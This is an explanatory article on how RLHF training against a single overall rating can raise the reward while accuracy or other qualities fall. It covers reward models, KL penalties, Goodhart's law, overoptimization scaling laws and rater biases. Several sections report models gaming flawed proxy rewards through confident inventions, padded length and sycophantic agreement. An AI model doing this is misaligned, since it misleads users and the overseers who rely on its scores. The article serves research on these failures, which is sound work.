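# Quality Trade-offs Hidden by Training on a Single Overall Rating

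## What are an overall rating and a broken-down evaluation?

Generative models are programs that write text, describe images or hold a conversation. Developers usually train them first to imitate examples and then to raise a score. That score is often an overall rating, a single number for a whole output, which may come from a person, a formula that compares texts or another model. But a summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but hard to read, and its overall rating can rise while its accuracy, completeness or readability gets worse. A broken-down (or "disaggregated") evaluation reports each quality separately, so readers can see when one gets worse.

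Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, includes a comparison of two summaries that divided their paid labelers. In the post, a woman planning her wedding worries that trying on dresses will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but leaves out the trouble with the bridal party. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

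The training data records only which summary won each of those votes. A labeler who chose the fuller summary may have decided that a small error mattered less than a large gap, or may have overlooked the error, and both votes look the same in the data. The researchers picked this pair out of ten disputed ones because it sets accuracy against coverage, so it is not typical. But most pairs in their training data went to a single labeler, so those pairs have no record of disagreement either.

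The labelers' instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of weight, but included the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Each labeler therefore had to decide case by case how to weigh one quality against another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) object to single scores because a single score hides whatever compromises the annotator made and gives no reason why one answer is better.

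### Where the single number comes from

The cheapest source is an automatic metric, a formula that compares an output with reference texts written by people. ROUGE, long the usual metric for summaries, counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. In its basic form it is a recall measure:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{reference } n\text{-grams that also occur in the output}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

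Other versions find the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. None of them checks whether a sentence is true. For example, one person might caption a photograph "A bald eagle sits on a perch" and another "A large bird standing on a tree". Measured against the first caption, the second matches only three words of seven: "a", "on" and "a". A false caption, "A bald eagle sits on a car", would match six of seven.

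Both of the true captions come from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, the paper that introduced the metric of that name for image captions. CIDEr gives more weight to informative words. It multiplies an n-gram's frequency in a caption by the logarithm of its rarity, meaning the total number of images divided by the number whose reference captions contain that n-gram. A phrase that turns up for every image gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. Each caption thus becomes a list of weights $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity (the overlap in direction of two such lists) between the candidate caption $c$ and the $m$ reference captions $s_j$:

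$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score averages this over n-grams of one to four words. Vedantam and colleagues expected people to optimize against it and noticed that the basic formula sometimes gave higher scores to long captions that repeated safe words. Their more robust variant, CIDEr-D, penalizes captions whose length differs from the references, caps the credit for repeated n-grams, no longer strips word endings, and multiplies the result by ten.

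The CIDEr paper proposes scoring a caption by its similarity to what most people write. Earlier studies had asked people to grade grammar, truth and coverage of the main content separately, but nobody had a good way to combine the grades. According to the paper, measuring similarity would avoid "arbitrary calls on weighing content, grammar, saliency". This seems only half right, because the metric still weighs these qualities through word statistics. How much a wrong colour lowers a caption's score, for example, depends on how rare the colour word is. The paper also reports that the caption most like a typical human one is often not the caption people judge best. Even when the test was similarity alone, the metric agreed with human judgments in 84 percent of pairs on one test set, and in 72 percent when both captions came from machines.

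People can give an overall rating by scoring one output (say, from 1 to 5) or by choosing the better of two. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the scores as supplementary data. A comparison also leaves out how much better one output is than the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) illustrates this with annotators' explanations. One response failed to follow its instruction and was rated far lower than the other, but the ranking recorded only which was better.

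The remaining source is a judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, describes the annotator who picks the better response as "human (or AI)", and the rest of the training procedure is the same either way. A judge can also score an output directly, sometimes by adding up points for many listed criteria. The policy (the model in training) receives only the total.

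### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of outputs to train a model. It starts from a supervised baseline, a model that has only learned to imitate example outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit posts paired with summaries by the posts' writers. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, some of which were written by their models and some by people.

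Next comes the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. To fit it, researchers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p = e^{r}$, this becomes a function of the difference between two scores:

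$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for each item, a lead of one point means 73 percent and a lead of two means 88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the reward model $r_\theta$ that makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs of a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$ for the same prompt $x$:

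$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the other output, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. In the second case, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the gap between the scores.

In the wedding example, a reward model trained only on the four-to-three vote would score the fuller summary log(4/3), or about 0.29 points, higher. Training would turn the labelers' disagreement about accuracy and coverage into a small lead for one summary. The same vote between two equally accurate summaries, one slightly better written, would produce the same lead.

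In the last step the reward model's output serves as a scalar reward. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised baseline, writes outputs for many prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

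The left part is the average reward of the policy $\pi$ over prompts from a dataset $D$. The right part is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, included this penalty. For a single output, the penalty is $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which subtracts about 0.12 points of reward from a summary that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. They use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes β as controlling how freely the optimizer can increase reward.

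The penalty does not protect accuracy or any other quality as such. It is large, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, where the new model puts a lot of probability on text that the old one found unlikely. A fluent false sentence that the supervised baseline would readily have written costs almost nothing. The exact solution makes this plain. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a simpler training method, starts by deriving the best possible policy for the objective above:

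$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability otherwise depends only on its reward and on how likely the starting model was to produce it. The formula also magnifies small differences in reward. At a β of 0.05, a lead of 0.29 points multiplies the odds of the fuller wedding summary against the accurate one by about 315. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a near-even vote can still lead the model to consistently favor one kind of output.

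By 2026, according to Lambert, leading developers had extended this recipe to many rounds of training, with part of the reward coming from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some developers also train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Preference-based rewards are still used, mainly where there is no single right answer, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of an explanation.

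### The component qualities

A component quality is one aspect of an output that a rater can judge by itself. Five of them recur in the research:

- Accuracy: the image, the source text or known facts support what the output states. Unsupported content goes by the name of hallucination.
- Completeness: the output contains the important information. Summarization studies call this coverage.
- Fluency: the text is grammatical and easy to follow.
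- Conciseness: it uses no more words than it needs.
- Caution: the model admits doubt, declines when it does not know the answer or when answering would be unsafe, and states a confidence that matches how often it is right.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers grade coherence (close to fluency), accuracy and coverage on scales from 1 to 7. A summary that makes any claim missing from the post, however small, can get at most 5 for accuracy, and one that lacks an important piece of information gets about 4 for coverage. The fuller of the two wedding summaries can therefore get no more than 5 for accuracy, while the other can get a 7 for accuracy but would do badly on coverage. Labelers rated overall quality as a fourth question with its own scale and could consider anything else they thought important, so the overall rating was not a sum of the other three.

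Hosking and colleagues used a finer breakdown of ten errors, each marked present or absent, including repetition, irrelevance, self-contradiction and factual mistakes. Refusing a reasonable request is also one of the ten, so a model can be marked down for being too cautious.

In fairness research, "disaggregated evaluation" often means reporting results separately for different groups of people, such as a face recognition system's error rates for women and for men. Here it means scoring each quality separately across all users.

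### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Suppose raters give a supervised baseline 4.5 out of 7 overall and 5.8 for accuracy. After RLHF, the model scores 5.5 overall and 5.3 for accuracy, so its accuracy fell even though its overall rating rose. We need the baseline's accuracy score to show this, because a model with poor accuracy after RLHF may have been just as inaccurate before it.

If accuracy is 6.0 instead, it still rose, but by less than the headline score. Stiennon and colleagues found gains over the supervised baselines on all their scales, most clearly in coverage. Someone told only that accuracy had lagged behind could easily mistake its gain for a decline. The sizes of gains are also hard to compare, because headline results often use a different unit. Stiennon and colleagues reported the share of summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written reference, which was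 61 percent for a model trained with feedback and 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. There is no fixed way to convert such a percentage into points on a 7-point scale.

A quality may also have had no effect on the overall rating. Such a finding is about the raters and doesn't show what training did to the quality. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark errors and another give overall scores, then fitted a regression to see how much each type of error lowered the score. Four of the ten error types got no weight. But each of the four occurred in fewer than 1 percent of outputs, so the raters had hardly any chance to react to them, and the result does not show that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

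The last case is a trade-off, in which one quality fell only because another rose and no available policy could have kept both. If a better policy could have kept both, the fall is a plain loss. The conflict in the wedding example came from the two summaries on offer rather than from the task. A third summary could have said that the writer fears crying at the dress fitting and offending her mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to assemble. That is accurate, covers the post and fits the study's limit of 48 tokens (word pieces). Coverage and conciseness, by contrast, do compete once a summary contains nothing superfluous. Researchers cannot distinguish a trade-off from a plain loss by comparing a single model before and after training. They have to train several policies with different priorities and see whether any of them does well on both qualities.

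## Why can the total rise while one quality falls?

The best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*$, only reweights the starting model's outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$. Average accuracy therefore changes only because some outputs become more common and others rarer. It falls if the outputs that become more common are mostly the less accurate ones, even when accuracy adds to the reward.

### How a reward moves each quality

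Let $q(y)$ be an output's score on one quality. Its average under the optimal policy is the starting model's average of $q\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the starting model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the old average of $q$ leaves a covariance, which is positive when outputs that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[q] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(q,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(q,\,r)$$

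In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the exact form for any bounded measure of behavior. The approximation on the right holds when β is large, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is then close to $1+r/\beta$.

If $q$ is the reward itself, the covariance cannot be negative, since $e^{r/\beta}$ increases with $r$. So the total never falls at the optimum, although the separate qualities may.

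The covariance that matters in training is measured across different outputs for the same prompt. A model may summarize easy posts accurately and fully and hard posts badly on both counts, so accuracy and completeness are correlated across the whole dataset. But among its summaries of any single post, the fuller ones may contain more errors.

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt with public reward models, and on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then used best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As *n* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The gap in average reward predicted the direction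 of change even though the researchers had measured it on a different model's answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of several qualities, with weights $w$. Suppose also that, across the starting model's outputs for a prompt, the qualities follow a joint normal distribution with means $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The optimal policy then has a density proportional to

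$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (q-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(q-m)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,w^{\top}q\Big)$$

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution with the same covariance matrix but with means $m + Sw/\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Reward Bias Substitution* to prove that tests on a fixed set of outputs cannot distinguish a successful reward correction from a harmful one.

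So each quality changes by exactly its entry in $Sw/\beta$. Its own weight always raises it, while the weights on other qualities raise or lower it depending on whether those qualities have a positive or negative covariance with it. The table assumes β = 1 and a variance of 1 for both qualities.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on completeness | Correlation | Change in accuracy | Change in completeness | Change in total |
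|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.24 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

In the top row, accuracy gains 0.2 from its own weight but loses 0.5 because fuller outputs tend to be less accurate, so it falls by 0.3 despite its positive weight in the reward. In the bottom row, accuracy has no weight but still rises because it is positively correlated with a quality that does. Positive correlations like this could explain why all the qualities that Stiennon and colleagues measured rose together.

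If accuracy and completeness both have a variance of 1, accuracy falls whenever their correlation is below −0.2, which is minus the ratio of accuracy's weight to completeness's. If outputs differ twice as much in completeness as in accuracy (in standard deviations), accuracy falls whenever the correlation is below −0.1. A quality that hardly varies between the starting model's outputs can hardly rise or fall.

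The fall in accuracy in the top row was avoidable. Weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 1.2 on completeness would have kept accuracy the same and still raised completeness by 0.9, with the policy moving only slightly further from its starting model (a KL divergence of 0.54 instead of 0.42). But this assumes a normal distribution, in which every combination of qualities occurs somewhere among the outputs, and real outputs cover fewer combinations.

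The normal model also oversimplifies strong optimization. Halving β doubles every change in the table, so a quality that rises at first keeps rising however small β gets.

### Why correlations measured before training can fail

Outside the normal model, a quality can rise and then fall as β decreases, even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose half of a model's answers are vague and wrong and get a reward of 0. Another 49 percent are accurate and get 1. The last 1 percent are confident inventions, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 4. Accuracy and reward have a positive covariance, so the first-order rule predicts that accuracy will rise. At β = 1 it does, from 49 to 56 percent of answers. At β = 0.5 it drops to 11 percent, because the probability of the inventions relative to the vague answers is multiplied by $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000. The average reward rises from 0.53 to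 1.48 at β = 1 and 3.62 at β = 0.5.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents a similar case with five possible outputs. As optimization against a flawed score gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

The reward model's mistakes are also likely to get worse as the policy changes, because the reward model learned from outputs of earlier models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

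This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They trace the modern formulation to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin and many of the ideas behind it to papers by Donald Campbell (1969) and Charles Goodhart (1975). They also use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the law into four kinds:

- Regressional: the measure contains random noise, so selecting for it partly selects for luck.
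- Extremal: the measure tracks quality in ordinary cases and stops doing so in extreme ones, as with very long answers.
- Causal: a feature goes along with quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the system under evaluation actively manipulates the measure.

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the noise alone cannot make the expected true reward fall as the proxy rises. The expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, $\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})/[\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})]$, which is half when the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the declines they saw mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

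Human judgments were too expensive for measuring these declines in detail, so the researchers let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, either by best-of-*n* sampling or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted well:

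$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Each method has its own constants $a$ and $b$. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps growing. The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-*n* and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

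Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so policies could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. Larger policies did not reach their peak gold score noticeably earlier than smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The gold score is itself an overall rating, so the curves show when overall quality falls but not when a single component does. Accuracy could fall from the first training step while the gold score is still rising.

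*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. Their experiments selected and reweighted outputs from a fixed model, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for a policy in training.

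The gold score can level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy, each against a Qwen-based and a Llama-based proxy. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then leveled off, and 41 to 66 percent of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rewards based on lists of criteria, the gold score on unfamiliar medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent.

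Wang and colleagues also asked their policies factual questions, and the share of correct answers fell in all four pairings, although the gold reward had ended above its starting point in each:

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Correct | Unanswered | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (supervised baseline) | 41% | 10% | 46% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 39% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 64% |
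| Llama | None (supervised baseline) | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | Too few to say |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the answers given were correct. The Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy gave fewer correct answers mostly because it refused more often, and the answers it did give were right more often. Its accuracy therefore fell only if refusals count as failures. Both policies trained against the Qwen proxy got worse by either measure.

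The first-order rule clearly failed in one part of the same experiment. Wang and colleagues asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist. Among the starting Qwen policy's answers, the Llama proxy scored invented details about the same as honest uncertainty, which suggests that training would leave inventions about as common as before. Instead, they fell from 83 to 17 percent of answers. With the same proxy, inventions in the trained policy's answers scored about half a standard deviation lower. The relationship between invention and reward had changed because the outputs had changed.

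### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of the proposal feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

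In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The employer pays a rate $\alpha_1$ per unit of measured performance and nothing for the other task. The agent increases effort on the measured task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. The effect on the unmeasured task follows from the second derivatives of the cost function:

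$$\frac{\partial t_2}{\partial \alpha_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on $C_{12}$. If work on one task makes the other more costly, as when both compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and the unmeasured task suffers. If work on one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and paying for tests improves both. The best rate of pay takes this into account:

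$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,\big(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\big)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk (not a reward here), and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. If $B_1$, $B_2$, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are all 1 and there is no noise, the employer should pay 0.5 when $C_{12}$ is 0.5 and 1.5 when it is −0.5.

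The mathematics is the same as in the worked example above. For normally distributed qualities, a policy that shifts the means by $\mu$ gains $w^{\top}\mu$ in reward and incurs a KL penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu^{\top}S^{-1}\mu$, which corresponds to the agent's cost. With two qualities, a negative correlation makes them competing tasks and a positive one makes them complementary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known conclusion is that a fixed wage, with no performance bonus, can be the best contract. Their example is a home contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the two tasks draw on a single pool of effort, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality draws all effort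 away from the details, whereas a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to split their time as the homeowner asks.

The conclusion doesn't hold if the tasks help each other, if the employer can check quality in some other way, or if different people can do the two jobs. It also seems a poor guide to whether developers should use RLHF at all, because a reward model usually does measure accuracy, though badly, and improving one of a policy's qualities rarely takes as much from another as an hour spent on one task takes from the time left for the other.

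### Rewards that leave a quality out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI rewards, like contracts, routinely leave things out because covering every case is impossible or too costly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how bad the results of these omissions can be.

In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. An optimizer receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

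"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of those two and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. Optimization might first bring all four to 5, a total of 20. If no value can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

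Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the damage has no limit. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something eventually drives people's total utility below any given level. Accuracy, measured as the share of true statements, cannot fall below zero, so this unlimited loss does not carry over literally to the qualities of a text.

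In the worked example, a quality with no weight could rise, which seems to contradict the theorem on omitted attributes. The results differ because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the optimizer reach any feasible state, however unlike the starting point, while a KL penalty keeps the policy near outputs that its starting model would have written. If accuracy and completeness usually occur together in those outputs, rewarding completeness also raises accuracy. A developer can rely on this less as the penalty gets weaker.

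Two changes to the model remove the guaranteed loss. The first is to require the optimizer to keep the omitted attributes where they are. If the proxy reward also reflects how people value the remaining attributes, every increase in it raises total utility. The second is to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes where an improvement is currently worth most for the resources it uses. Small steps then raise total utility, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and does not move faster than people can revise the reward. Both changes are hard to make because someone has to know that an attribute exists and be able to measure it before they can hold it fixed or notice that it now matters most.

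## Which qualities does an overall rating count?

A reward model fitted to overall ratings can only pick up qualities that raters noticed and cared about. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used the checklist of ten errors described earlier to measure which qualities these were.

### What each error costs

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Four language models of 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. The crowdworkers who gave the overall scores never saw the checklist and simply rated, from 1 to 5, how happy they would be to receive the text. To relate those scores to the errors that other crowdworkers had marked, the researchers used a Lasso regression, which in its usual form looks for the weights $b$ that minimize

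$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(s_i-b_0-\sum_k b_k e_{ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_k |b_k|$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall score of text $i$, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the text contains error $k$ and 0 if not. The last term penalizes large weights, so errors that explain little of the score get a weight of exactly zero.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting the source text or request) lowered it much less.

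The penalty helps explain why the four rarest errors got no weight. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. In its usual form, the Lasso reduces an error's weight by α divided by the error's variance, if the error occurs independently of the others. An error found in 1 percent of texts has a variance of about 0.01, so it would have to lower the rating by a full point on the five-point scale before it got any weight. Refusals occurred in about 2 percent of texts and still got the largest weight, so their real effect is probably larger than the estimate.

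The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them much or don't notice them. Raters can see a refusal at a glance, but to catch a factual error they have to look up the fact. Agreement between raters was highest for refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and lowest for factual errors (0.64).

### Confident mistakes

The second experiment suggests that raters miss most factual errors. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new texts and varied their tone with instructions that the raters couldn't see. They told the model to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, or to use simple or complex language. They also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

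| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. A developer who trained a separate accuracy reward on these crowdworkers' marks would have rewarded the assertive texts, which were probably the least accurate of the three. Complexity mattered less. Crowdworkers marked 5.1 percent of the simple texts and 4.4 percent of the complex ones.

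The researchers knew the hypothesis when they checked the texts and had only about 60 examples per instruction. The rates of 12.5 and 24.6 percent correspond to roughly 6 and 14 texts, so the difference between them could be chance. The gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is much less likely to be chance. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

A third group of raters scored how assertive each text was, and these scores correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. An assertive tone may raise the rating, or good answers may simply sound more assured. Texts written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings, which suggests that tone matters, but the instruction also changed their content.

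There is much less evidence about training. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores to train Command. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a proper test would need to compare models trained from the same base model.

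### First impressions

Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because raters' overall impression of a text affects their answers. Hosking and colleagues found this with a test included mainly to check that raters were paying attention. They showed some texts next to a request other than the one the model had answered. Raters should mark such a text down for relevance, but its factual accuracy hasn't changed, and the instructions told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed about the same.

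Psychologists call this the halo effect. Some raters may instead have counted an answer to the wrong question as false, but that wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions.

Checking for specific errors also influences the overall score. Raters who had just completed the error checklist gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every error than the scores of raters who hadn't seen it. The qualities that count toward an overall rating therefore depend partly on what the developer asked raters just before.

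Language models used as judges have similar trouble scoring qualities separately. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that the model's scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly reflected one common factor. This could be a halo effect, or good answers may tend to be good in all three respects.

Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) tried to separate the two explanations. Twelve LLM judges scored student essays on several qualities, and a statistical model then subtracted what the essay's general quality and the judge's severity could explain. Any correlation left between the scores counts as halo. A first comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both scored the same kinds of qualities on the same two sets of English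 essays, the median judge had less halo than the human raters. On the first set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the values shift a lot with the calibration.

The remedy, scoring each quality in a separate call, has better support. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges do this instead of scoring all the qualities at once, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

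### What raters reward in larger datasets

Hosking and colleagues chose their ten errors in advance. Two studies from 2026 looked at a wider range of features in much larger collections of human feedback.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important various qualities were to them, then rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They put helpfulness (90 out of 100) and factuality (89) at the top. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and estimated how the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation:

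| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.1 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length was the strongest feature in the table, although the survey had no question about it. (The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries was also biased towards length.) Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, whereas the density of numbers and names made almost no difference to that perception. But nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy itself mattered. Length may also be a proxy for other things that longer answers contain. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length was only 1.8 points.

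People do seem to mean what they say about their priorities. Participants who put more weight on a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but they did not clearly reward the measurable text features that Chen and colleagues had picked to represent it. This fits the results on assertive texts. Raters seem to reward the accuracy they perceive, and a confident or long answer can seem more accurate without being so.

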